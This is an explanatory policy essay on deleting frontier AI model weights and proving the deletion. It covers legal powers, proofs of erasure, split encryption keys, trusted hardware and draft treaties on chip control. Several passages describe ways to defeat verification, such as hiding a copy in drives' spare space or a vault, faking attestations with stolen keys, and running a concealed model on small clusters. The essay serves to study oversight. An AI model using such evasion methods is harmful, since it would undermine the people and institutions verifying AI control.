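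A promise to preserve weights for the lifetime of the company also does not cover what happens to them afterwards. If a developer went bankrupt, its weights would be among its most valuable assets, and its creditors would want them sold. The promise would lapse when there might be no money left to guard the files. A plan for bankruptcy, which could include deleting the weights, would be at least as useful as the promise.

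### What American law can require

The June order stretched export law but did not require deletion. The Commerce Department cited its power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither explains very well why the order covered every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown adds that the department had treated remote use of software as a non-export in three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014.

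Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* similarly argues that it is a considerable stretch to claim Anthropic has released the technology to someone who sends Fable 5 a question and reads the answer, because that person never sees the model's weights or code. The department might reply that access makes distillation possible. The essay doubts that this argument would succeed, because export rules do not treat distributing a finished program as releasing its source code, even though an expert can partly reconstruct the source code from the program.

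Export controls would fit the weights much more easily. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 that controlled the export of some weights, but the Trump administration announced that May that it was rescinding the rule. Some lawyers now describe it as repealed, others as merely unenforced. Even if a later government revived it, the rule would only stop a company from sending weights abroad or showing them to foreign staff. Export controls are meant to keep the file on American servers and in the hands of American employees, so they are a poor tool for getting it destroyed.

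In an earlier dispute, the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's ban on using its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Officials reportedly threatened to use another law, the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War and lets the president require companies to prioritise government orders. After talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a "supply chain risk". A federal judge blocked both measures, and the government appealed, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*.

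The Defense Production Act is mainly a way to make companies supply things. A government that used it to obtain a model would want the weights intact, and might want its own copy. An official who expects to need a model later has little reason to ask for its deletion. The two disputes came within a few months of each other, under the same administration, which first wanted fewer restrictions on Anthropic's models and then far more.

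The government's other instrument is voluntary testing before release, which the executive order of June 2026 calls for. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October that the administration had still not published the framework for this testing. Testing could lead a developer to delay a release or add safeguards, but the order gives the testers no power to have a model destroyed.

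Testing has also become less voluntary since the action against Anthropic. In July, a congressman on a House committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" (S&P Global, 2026). He also confirmed that no other department had formally reviewed the June letter, and said that the law did not require such a review. A developer deciding whether to cooperate has to allow for the possibility of receiving a similar letter.

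The FTC's deletion orders do reach trained models, but only in cases about how a company obtained or used data.

### What the European Union can require

The European Union has a more explicit power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

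These measures cover the model's supply on the European market, so a provider could comply and still offer it elsewhere. The Act defines a recall only for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. A recall means getting the system returned to the provider, taking it out of service or disabling its use. Returning a dangerous model to its maker would not help as it does with a faulty appliance, because the maker's own copies are the problem.

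Article 93 also allows something close to removal by consent. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The provider of a powerful model that the Act classes as posing systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce that risk. The Commission can make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

A provider could probably offer to delete the weights, and the promise would then be legally binding, but a provider would rarely have a reason to offer so much. Anthropic satisfied the Commerce Department with a classifier and closer cooperation, and a provider dealing with the European Commission would presumably begin with something similar. If a provider did offer deletion, the Commission would have to decide what to accept as evidence that no copy remained, because Article 93 does not specify any.

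## Proofs of erasure: what cryptography can and cannot show

A regulator that accepted a developer's offer to delete a model would want better evidence than a signed statement. Cryptographers have devised proofs of erasure, which let a verifier confirm that a device has overwritten its memory without having to trust the device. These proofs can show that a particular server no longer holds a model, but they can't rule out a copy on another machine. An alternative is to keep the weights encrypted from the start of training, so that destroying one key makes every copy unreadable.

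### Overwriting everything

Malicious software can hide in the cheap sensors that help run power grids and water systems. Searching for it remotely is unreliable, because the infected sensor has to report on itself. Perito and Tsudik (2010), in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, proposed replacing everything in the sensor's memory instead. Their protocol works as follows:

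1. The verifier generates as much random data as the device can store, and sends it.
2. The device writes the data into its memory, over whatever was there before.
3. The device uses a key to calculate a short code from all of the data, and sends back the code. The key is the last part of the random data to arrive.
4. The verifier, which has kept the data, repeats the calculation and compares the two codes.

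If malware kept even a small program in memory, some of the random data would not fit, because random data can't be compressed. Without all of the data, the device would almost certainly return the wrong code.

The key has to come last because a device can calculate an ordinary hash as the data arrives, discarding each piece after use. With a keyed code, the device can't start until it has the key, and by then it must already be storing all the data.

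In the simplest version, the device sends all the data back. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers*, a 2019 paper, gives an exact definition that even this version meets. At some step of the protocol, the device must hold the same data as the verifier, and that data must be as large as the device's entire writable memory.

Perito and Tsudik tried their protocol on a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory. Sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and calculating the code took another 28 to 95 seconds, depending on the method.

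### What the proof assumes

The verifier has to know how much the device can store, because a device with a secret extra chip could hold both the random data and the old program. Perito and Tsudik assumed that the attacker could not alter the hardware, and noted that no purely software-based check can work against someone who can. Their assumption was reasonable because the attacker was malware that the sensor's owner wanted to remove. When a developer gives up a model, the suspect is the developer, who owns the hardware and can alter it.

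Inspectors would therefore have to examine the machines and count the drives. Even then, the owner could mislead them about capacity, because solid-state drives contain spare memory that is hidden from the user, often 7 per cent or more of the advertised amount. On a site with 1 petabyte of such drives, 7 per cent is 70 terabytes, enough for 35 copies of a 2-terabyte model. The owner would need to modify the drives' internal software to use this space, which is difficult but probably possible for a state.

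The device must also have no outside help, because if it could send the random data to a second computer and fetch it back when asked, it would not need to overwrite anything. Perito and Tsudik suggested jamming the sensor's radio to prevent this. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) showed that complete isolation is unnecessary if the link to any helper is slow. The verifier asks a series of quick questions and times the answers, so a device that had to fetch data from a distant helper would reply too late.

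Later protocols also assume that the device cannot regenerate data it has not stored before the verifier's deadline. Sending enough data to fill the memory is slow, so these protocols send a short random seed from which the device generates the data itself. But a cheat could keep the seed, use the memory for something else and regenerate whatever the verifier asked for. To prevent this, the protocol makes each block of data depend on several earlier blocks, so that rebuilding a missing block takes a long chain of calculations, and the verifier sets a deadline too short to complete it.

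Every known design has a drawback. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) compared seven protocols on three small devices and found that none was best in all conditions. An early seed-based protocol from 2011 can erase the whole memory, but its running time grows with the square of the memory's size. A faster one from 2014 provably erases only one thirty-second of the memory. For the protocols of Bursuc and colleagues, the proportion provably erased depends on the number of timed questions. With 71 questions and 8 kilobytes of memory, the verifier can be sure that 90 per cent has been erased if it accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheat succeeds.

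### A petabyte with a model hidden in it

Suppose a site can store 1 petabyte, or 1,000 terabytes, and its owner wants to keep a secret model of 2 terabytes. The owner has to discard 2 terabytes of the verifier's random data to make room, which is 0.2 per cent of the total. Instead of checking everything, the verifier asks for the contents of blocks chosen at random. The owner has a 99.8 per cent chance of still holding any one of them, so the chance of answering *k* questions correctly is

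0.998ᵏ

At *k* = 3,000 this is about 0.25 per cent, so the verifier would catch the owner 399 times out of 400. If each block is 4 kilobytes, the answers total only 12 megabytes.

Perito and Tsudik suggested the same kind of sampling for sensors. In their example, malware occupies 1 per cent of the memory and the verifier checks 512 blocks. They put the chance of detection at 99.94 per cent, but their formula gives about 99.4 per cent, so the malware would escape detection roughly ten times as often as their figure implies.

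A smaller model is harder to detect. If the owner compressed the 2-terabyte model to half a terabyte, it would occupy only 0.05 per cent of the site, and a verifier asking 3,000 questions would miss it about 22 per cent of the time. Bringing the chance of a miss back to 0.25 per cent would take about 12,000 questions, which is still few enough that sampling is not the main obstacle.

Filling the memory is the slow part. Sending 1 petabyte at 10 gigabytes a second takes about 28 hours, and the site can do little else in the meantime. The owner would also have to move all its legitimate data elsewhere first, including customers' files and any models it was allowed to keep. It could move the hidden model out with them, inside an encrypted archive that the inspectors couldn't read.

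### Trials on AI servers

Engineers have begun to adapt these protocols to the machines that run large models. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes an engineering company's early experiments with the approach of Bursuc and colleagues. The company first wiped a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, overwriting more than 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of working memory as well as an attached drive. It then moved on to a server with Nvidia H200 chips.

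The deadline has to satisfy a simple condition. Let *q* be the number of hash calculations a cheat can do before it expires, and *γ* the smallest number needed to rebuild a missing block. The wipe is secure if

*q* < *γ*

The server's main processor could do 40.9 million calculations a second. Amodo Design assumed a deadline of one millisecond, which allows *q* = 40,900 calculations, and chose *γ* = 65,536. On these figures, a cheat whose hardware was more than 1.6 times as fast as the verifier believed could rebuild blocks in time. The company considers one millisecond generous for a reply in a modern data centre, so a verifier could probably widen the margin by shortening the deadline.

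Blocks that are easy to rebuild are useless as evidence, so the server has to calculate far more blocks than it keeps. For 130 gibibytes of memory, it would have had to calculate about 2,000 times as many blocks as it kept, taking about 61 hours. Amodo Design reduced the work by dividing the memory into many sections and treating each separately. Scaling up from its tests, Amodo Design estimates that one compute tray of Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take 43 minutes if the disks were left out.

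The disks are much slower. A 1-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes a second started fast but averaged only about 160, and took more than an hour and a half to fill. A GB200 system with 15 terabytes of storage might take over 24 hours, though writing to several drives at once could reduce this. These figures are preliminary, and the company has already corrected an earlier version.

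All the machines at a site have to be wiped at the same time, because otherwise the owner could keep moving the model to machines the verifier hasn't reached. Each machine also has to keep a little software running, which leaves some memory unwiped. Amodo Design hopes to reduce this to less than 1 gibibyte per machine. That is a tiny fraction of a server's memory, but about 1,900 machines with 1 gibibyte unwiped could together hold a 2-terabyte model.

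Another difficulty is telling one server's memory from its neighbour's. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American AI safety organisation, estimates that a server reads its own memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds. Fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. A precise clock close to the server should be able to detect this difference, but Cankaya knows of no one who has demonstrated it over a network. Disconnecting the server from its neighbours would avoid the problem.

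For a single deletion, a recipient might do better without proofs of erasure. Working memory loses its contents soon after the power is turned off, and a shredder can destroy the disks. Shredding also prevents laboratory recovery of the data. Gil-Pons and colleagues point out that erasure protocols aim to remove malware, not to stop advanced forensic methods from recovering old data. The proofs are more useful when the holder wants to keep expensive machines in service, or when an agreement requires regular wipes.

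The usual reference for destroying data is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It distinguishes "clear", which overwrites the storage a user can normally reach, from "purge", which should prevent recovery even by a well-equipped laboratory, and "destroy", which also makes the drive unusable. The second revision, published in September 2025, concentrates on how an organisation should manage and document this work and leaves most device-specific instructions to other standards. The guidelines are meant for organisations that want their data gone, so following them carefully would not reassure a recipient who suspected the holder of keeping a copy on another drive.

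### The drive in the vault

Suppose two developers have wiped every machine they declared, but one also has a copy of the weights on an unplugged drive in a bank vault. The verifier's queries go only to the declared machines, whose responses depend only on what they contain, and that is the same in both cases. If the honest developer passes a test 99 per cent of the time, the cheat therefore does too.

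No protocol can rule out a copy on a drive that takes no part in the exchange. A developer can prove that it has a file by answering a question that requires the file, but it cannot prove that it lacks one, because a developer that secretly kept the file can decline to answer, just as an honest one would have to. A proof of erasure works for a single device only because the device's memory is limited and the verifier can fill it, which no verifier could do for all the storage in the world.

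Passing the test should therefore not change an observer's suspicion that a spare copy exists elsewhere. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) likewise treat finding hidden data centres as a separate problem from checking known ones, and look partly to whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence services to solve it.

The recipient would learn much more from a proof of erasure if the weights had never left a closed site. Guards from both sides could watch the building from before training begins, search everyone who leaves, and limit its outside connection to 1 kilobit a second. Sending 2 terabytes over that connection would take about 500 years. Wiping every device in the building would then probably remove every copy.

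*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes keeping weights inside one closely monitored data centre as a promising approach. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes purpose-built sites with strict internal partitions and one-way data links, and concludes that they can be built today with proven technology. But RAND designed these sites to protect an owner's models from foreign states. A recipient would also need protection against the owner, and a developer that has already trained its model on ordinary servers can't supply the missing record of where the weights have been.

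### Deletion with quantum states

The argument about the vault relies on the fact that anyone can copy an ordinary file, but physics does not in general allow anyone to copy an unknown quantum state. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) describes a form of encryption that uses this limit to let the recipient of a message prove that they have given up the chance to read it.

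The sender encodes random bits in quantum particles, preparing each particle in one of two ways and keeping the choice secret. Measuring a particle reliably reveals its bit only if the measurement matches the preparation, and the wrong measurement destroys the bit. Particles prepared the first way carry the bits that hide the message, and the rest serve as a check. To delete the message, the recipient measures every particle the second way and reports the results. If the results for the check particles match the bits the sender encoded, the recipient must have destroyed the bits needed to read the message, and even learning the key later will not help.

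Broadbent and Islam compare this to returning a locked safe. The owner can be sure the borrower has not read the papers inside, provided the borrower never had the safe and the key at the same time.

Developers of AI models have had both. The weights already exist as ordinary files, and encoding them in quantum particles would make a new copy without affecting the old ones. The method would also fail for future models if the holder decrypted the weights to use them, because it could then save an ordinary copy. Size is another obstacle, since the scheme needs at least one particle for each bit of the message and a 2-terabyte model has 16 trillion bits.

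*Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion, Revisited* (2021) extends the idea to public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only one party can read it, and to senders who have no quantum equipment. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) combines certified deletion with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it. In principle, somebody could then run a borrowed model without seeing its weights, and afterwards prove that they had deleted it. This would need a quantum computer far beyond anything available, and even ordinary homomorphic encryption is much too slow for a frontier model.

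### Destroying the key instead of the files

Ordinary encryption offers a more practical way to delete a model, provided the developer sets it up before training begins. The developer encrypts the weights from the first checkpoint onwards, with a key that never leaves protected hardware. Backups and copies on a partner's server are then unreadable without the key. The parties can delete them all by destroying the key, without having to find the files.

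NIST accepts key destruction, which it calls cryptographic erase, as a way of purging a drive. This works only if the data was encrypted before it was stored and every copy of the key is gone. An unencrypted checkpoint from early in the work would defeat the arrangement if it was nearly as good as the final model. The key is also easy to hide, because a typical one has 256 bits and fits on a scrap of paper as 64 letters and digits.

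Splitting the key makes a secret copy less likely. Protected hardware can generate a key *K* and a random number *R* of the same length, then give *R* to the developer and *K* ⊕ *R* to the recipient. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Neither share reveals anything alone, but together they restore the key:

(*K* ⊕ *R*) ⊕ *R* = *K*

The recipient can delete the model by destroying its own share, even if the developer has kept copies of the other share. The recipient therefore no longer depends on the developer's word about deletion.

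With a two-way split, a fire at the recipient's office would also delete the model. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a secret among *n* parties so that any *k* of them can restore it. With five shares and a threshold of three, the model survives the loss of any two. But deleting it requires destroying *n* − *k* + 1 shares, in this case three. If the developer and its allies hold three of the five, the others can't delete the model without them.

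Splitting protects the key only while the model is not in use. To run the model, somebody has to combine the shares and decrypt the weights, and the owner of an ordinary server could then copy both the key and the weights. The arrangement therefore depends on hardware that can use the weights without revealing them to its owner.

### How far to trust the hardware

Chip makers already sell something of this kind, called a trusted execution environment, which is a protected area of a processor. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* explains that even the operating system can't read its memory, that debugging tools don't work inside it, and that it can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. Early versions had little memory and needed specially written software. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes newer ones that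 can protect a whole virtual machine.

The protection is spreading to large AI systems. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 graphics chips, is the first to extend it across a whole rack, and encrypts all the connections between its processors. But the weights may still be exposed inside the chips. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes scrambling the layout of weights in a chip's memory, argues that an attacker with access to that memory could reconstruct the model. Common AI software makes this easier because it stores the weights in large continuous blocks and reads them in a predictable order.

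Other attacks steal the keys. In October 2025 researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published one called TEE.fail, which needs less than $1,000 of equipment. They put a device between a server's processor and its memory modules, recorded the encrypted traffic and worked out secret keys from it, in some cases including the keys that sign attestations. Somebody with such a key can make an unprotected machine appear protected. A recipient could then see a valid attestation that the weights had never left the hardware while the owner was copying them.

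Intel and AMD responded that their products are not designed to resist an attacker with physical access to the machine. That is a fair position when a cloud company guards the building for its customers, but it leaves a serious gap when the hardware has to protect a secret from its owners, who have months to attack it in private.

Trust in the manufacturer is a further difficulty. Cankaya doubts that rival states would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone the suppliers' own. China would have to consider whether Nvidia had given Washington a backdoor, and the United States would have the same worry about Huawei and Beijing. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that existing AI chips might not be secure enough against well-resourced states, and Baker and colleagues warned in 2025 that insecure chips might need replacing. An arrangement between a company and its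 own government would be easier, because both may trust the same supplier and the government can inspect the building.

Layers of protection would help, because a thief inside a guarded site would have to defeat the chip and then get the weights past the guards. Cankaya notes that a state trying to cheat in secret fails if it is caught even once. But a single successful extraction of the unencrypted weights is enough to defeat deletion, because destroying the key afterwards deletes only the copies that are still encrypted.

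Developers would also have to accept the arrangement before training, when they do not know whether the model will be dangerous. They would have to pay for protected hardware and shared keys for every large model, and give an outsider the power to delete their most valuable asset. They have little reason to agree to this voluntarily, but a government could require it by law, or a customer such as a defence ministry could make it a condition of a contract.

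## Draft treaties that control chips instead of files

A government could require its own developers to accept split keys and guarded hardware, but developers abroad could ignore the requirement. Researchers at MIRI, the American AI safety organisation, have drafted an international agreement that would cover both groups. It would control the chips and leave existing weights where they are.

The earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building artificial superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. Both define superintelligence as an AI that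 could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

### Limits on training

Both drafts limit the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, counted in operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform.

- Below 10²² operations, a developer needs no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, the developer's government must report the training run to an international body beforehand, with the code and an estimate of the operations. The body's staff also get supervised access to the training data.
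- Above 10²⁴, the drafts ban training altogether.

A stricter limit of 10²³ operations applies to further training of any model that existed before the agreement. These limits are low compared with the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations it took to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier in August 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before it is trained.

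The drafts differ on who decides. The earlier one creates an agency with a 15-member council and treats 30 days of silence from the agency as approval. The November draft gives the council's seats to the United States and China, at least at first, and lets either country veto a decision. It also requires inspectors from both countries to approve each reported run in writing, at the site.

Under both drafts, a government must give the international body checkpoints of a reported model on request, including the final version, but the developer keeps its own copies. The November draft leaves some doubt about who else could see the checkpoints. One article requires the body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, while another bars countries from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. The second rule presumably prevails for weights, but a real treaty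 would have to make that clear.

### A register of chips

The drafts use Nvidia's H100 chip as their unit of computing power. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Within 120 days, each country would submit a register of these clusters, listing the chips' location, type and number, and their serial numbers where available. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

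The deadline looks optimistic even by Scher and colleagues' own estimates. In an appendix, they expect clusters of more than 10,000 H100s to be monitored on the first day and those of more than 1,000 by the tenth day, but they allow up to two years for the smallest clusters.

Under the drafts, companies could keep their chips and go on running existing models. This makes the agreement easier to accept than one that required deletion, since a developer that lost its next model would still have the income from its current one. Countries would also have a reason to join, because non-members generally could not buy chips. But refusing to join might not protect a country that persists in building superintelligence, because the drafts allow members to sabotage or bomb its facilities.

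### No duty to destroy weights

None of the 15 articles in either draft requires anyone to destroy a model's weights. A government that discovers a training run above the limit must report and halt it, but need not delete the partly trained model. The international body can order a pause when a model in training shows worrying abilities, but the pause does not require deletion either. If a country breaks the rules, the council can make it give up hardware.

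The clauses that come closest to covering model weights concern "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). A country that leaves the agreement must give up these assets and its large chip clusters, or make them permanently unusable. Neither draft defines the term, and the only example is equipment for making chips. A lawyer could argue that the weights of a powerful model also qualify. The departing country must also help certify that it will be unable to deploy dangerous AI systems, which would be hard if it still had the weights of one. But the drafts would probably name weights if they were meant to cover them.

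The draft treaties require proof that a chip has been destroyed. A broken or surplus chip counts as working until the international body has overseen its destruction and recorded it in a certificate. That certificate is much stronger evidence than a deletion certificate for a model, because a chip with a serial number, unlike a model, can exist in only one place.

### Why the drafts tolerate possession

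Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. They consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models, because developers have published the weights of many of them, but feasible to stop anyone from training them much further.

Chips are easier to control than files because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. A single Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print their finest patterns. China is developing its own supply chain, but Scher and colleagues still think monitoring production is quite feasible. Large clusters also use a lot of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect.

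The authors expect some owners to refuse to volunteer their chips, and they think that even willing countries would suspect each other of hiding some. Governments would therefore have to look for chips using sales records, inspections, interviews and intelligence. It would be even riskier to rely on owners to volunteer weights, because weights leave far fewer traces than chips.

The drafts focus on training partly because it is easier to recognise than forbidden use. Chips training a model together exchange far more data than chips running one. An inspector could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips so that they can run a model but not train a large one. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and a very slow connection outside the group.

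Nobody can tell from a cable whether a model is being asked a permitted question or a dangerous one. Scher and colleagues accept that if running a model could itself cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which "would require more invasive measures". They therefore want an agreement in place before anyone trains such a model.

A limit on new training may already be too late. According to the paper, the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence by much, which made monitoring easier. Less than a year later, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which is skilled at exploiting software flaws. That is a different danger from superintelligence, but it comes from running the model, so a limit on new training would not address it.

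### Running a hidden copy

Even if an agreement did require a developer to delete a model, a developer that kept a copy could run it without exceeding the drafts' limit on unregistered chips. Sixteen H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, have 1,280 gigabytes in total. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits each needs about 1,000 gigabytes, which leaves about 280 for the working data that builds up during each conversation.

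This spare memory would limit the number of users, and the model would probably answer more slowly than a commercial service, but a small team planning a cyberattack would not need to serve millions of people.

Kimi K3 would not fit on 16 H100s, because its published files take up 1,560 gigabytes and the chips have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. However, the drafts limit a cluster by its speed rather than its memory. Nvidia's H200 calculates about as fast as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes, so 16 H200s would stay within the limit and have 2,256 gigabytes, enough for K3. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to 8 H100s. Those would still have 640 gigabytes, enough for a trillion parameters at 4 bits each.

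The drafts ban the use of small clusters for forbidden training but do not restrict which models those clusters may run. The owner could also train the hidden copy a little further, since runs below 10²² operations need no approval and 16 H100s take about a week to reach that figure. Removing a model's safeguards can take far fewer operations.

Baker and colleagues exclude such small-scale use from their 2025 proposal for checking compliance with AI agreements. They cover only activities that use thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on everyone else. That threshold is sensible for rules on frontier training, but a hidden copy running on 16 chips falls well below it.

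### Training records as an inventory

A deletion agreement needs a list of what to delete. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which both drafts cite as a precedent, named the warships that each country had to scrap. A list of AI models would be harder to compile, because battleships were hard to hide and a developer may have trained models that no outsider has heard of.

Records of chip use could help provide the list. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data centre logs what its chips do and a verifier checks the log, for instance by rerunning some of the work. The data centre has to show that any unexplained chip time is too little for a forbidden training run.

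The log has to be very complete. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s running all year, which comes to 87.6 million chip-hours. At half its top speed for 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. If the log accounts for 99 per cent of the time, the missing 876,000 chip-hours are still enough for

876,000 × 3.6 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ operations

or about three runs at the limit of 10²⁴. To rule out even one, the log would have to explain about 99.7 per cent of the time.

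A log of chip time shows that somebody trained something, but it does not identify the resulting model. To make the model identifiable, the data centre could also record a hash of each checkpoint during training. A device that the owner cannot tamper with would sign each hash together with the date and place, and the verifier would keep the signed record. A hash does not reveal the weights, so the developer would not have to hand over a copy of the model.

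The verifier could later choose two neighbouring checkpoints and have the site repeat the training between them under supervision. If the repeated training reproduced the second checkpoint, the record would be genuine. The full records would show which models existed, when each finished training and which older model it started from. An agreement could then require a state to delete a particular model and everything trained from it, including fine-tuned versions that a search for matching files would miss.

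Some of the equipment for this has only been proposed. Scher and Thiergart discuss a secure processor, attached to an AI chip, that could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. In 2024 they thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

Like the production records of South Africa's enrichment plant, these logs would help show whether a declaration was complete, but not how many copies of each model exist. A compressed version of a model would also be easy to miss, because making one takes very little computing.

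The records would not cover models trained before logging began, including every model that exists today. A verifier could ask for a developer's old job schedules, cloud invoices and electricity bills, which might reveal a large unreported training run. But without signed hashes, nobody could be sure which file the run had produced, so a developer asked to surrender that model could offer a weaker one from the same month.

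### Auditing what leaves a data centre

Recent work has also looked at how to check which models a declared data centre is running. Cankaya, whose timing estimates for erasure checks came up earlier, has proposed a way for two countries to do this without trusting each other's electronics:

1. The site sends its answers to users through an optical fibre. A glass splitter, which contains no electronics, copies the signal to a computer that belongs to the verifier.
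2. That computer calculates hashes of the outgoing data and sends them to the verifier's own country. The site's operator can check that nothing else leaves with them.
3. The verifier chooses some answers to audit. The operator supplies the original questions and the weights to a sealed room in the same building.
4. Computers in the room repeat the calculation and compare the hashes. Only a signed verdict leaves the room.

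The number of audits needed depends on how much cheating the verifier wants to rule out, not on the size of the site. If a share *p* of the answers breaks the rules, the chance that *n* random audits all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*pn*)

If a fraction *p* of the answers break the rules, the chance that *n* random audits all come back clean falls to 5 per cent when *pn* is about 3. After 300 clean audits, the verifier can therefore be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the answers break the rules. After 10,000, that upper limit falls to 0.03 per cent.

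Suppose a site sends out 10 million answers a day, and 1,000 of them secretly come from a model it has promised to delete. A verifier who audits 10,000 answers a day would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of the 1,000 on the first day and about a 95 per cent chance within three days. Regular use of a forbidden model at a declared site would therefore be risky. But the audit would not detect a model whose answers never leave the building, or one running on 16 chips elsewhere.

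Training is harder to audit because it does not divide neatly into questions and answers. The operator might have to devote the whole data centre to the audit to repeat part of a training run. The design is also at an early stage, and many parts need extensive work.

### How much is ready

Baker and colleagues propose six separate layers of checks, so that if a cheat defeats one, another may still catch them. The first uses security features inside AI chips. Two use external devices, one to intercept data passing between chips and the other to measure things such as power use. The last three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence services.

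The personnel layers need little new technology and could start soonest, but they depend on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until engineers have made substantial progress. They found a plausible way to address every problem they identified, but many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested against attempts to defeat them.

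Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chip features able to withstand a state cheating in secret are two to five years away. The estimate was over a year old when they cited it, but they left it unchanged because they had seen no significant progress since. Until such features are ready, they would put inspectors in the data centres or switch the chips off. MIRI's *Summary* likewise judges that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras almost immediately.

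### Training the model again

Limits on chips could be more useful for preventing a developer from rebuilding a deleted model than for finding a hidden copy. The estimates below come from Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their top speed.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² operations | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Difficulty of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
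| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Probably difficult |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Challenging |

A developer that deleted a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train, but kept the data and code, could repeat the calculation in about 12 days with 100,000 H100s. Testing, fixing hardware faults and other work would add time, but the delay might still be only a few months. If the agreement also limited the developer to 1,000 of these chips, the calculation alone would take more than three years.

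This protection weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the developer would need a ninth as many after two years, and 1,000 chips could do the work in about 130 days. A model equal to the deleted one would take roughly 10²⁴ operations after about four years and 10²² after eight or nine, which 16 H100s can perform in a week.

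The estimate is an average, and a single discovery can have a larger effect. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. The drafts therefore also ban research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. The authors dislike this restriction but argue that without it, home computers would eventually become powerful enough to be dangerous.

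A research ban would be hard to enforce, because a few people with ordinary equipment can work out a better training method. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies have around 5,000 researchers, which they think is few enough for governments to track many of them. But the ban would have to hold for as long as the agreement lasts, and a single leak would be enough to make a method available to others.

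The authors also considered destroying the chips. If governments dismantled the existing chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The authors decided the longer delay was not clearly worth losing all the harmless uses of AI.

### Secret sites

The table shows that a cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach the ban's threshold in 12 days, yet the authors become unsure of finding clusters at about that size. They also estimate that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, so a hidden cluster would not need chips from a monitored factory.

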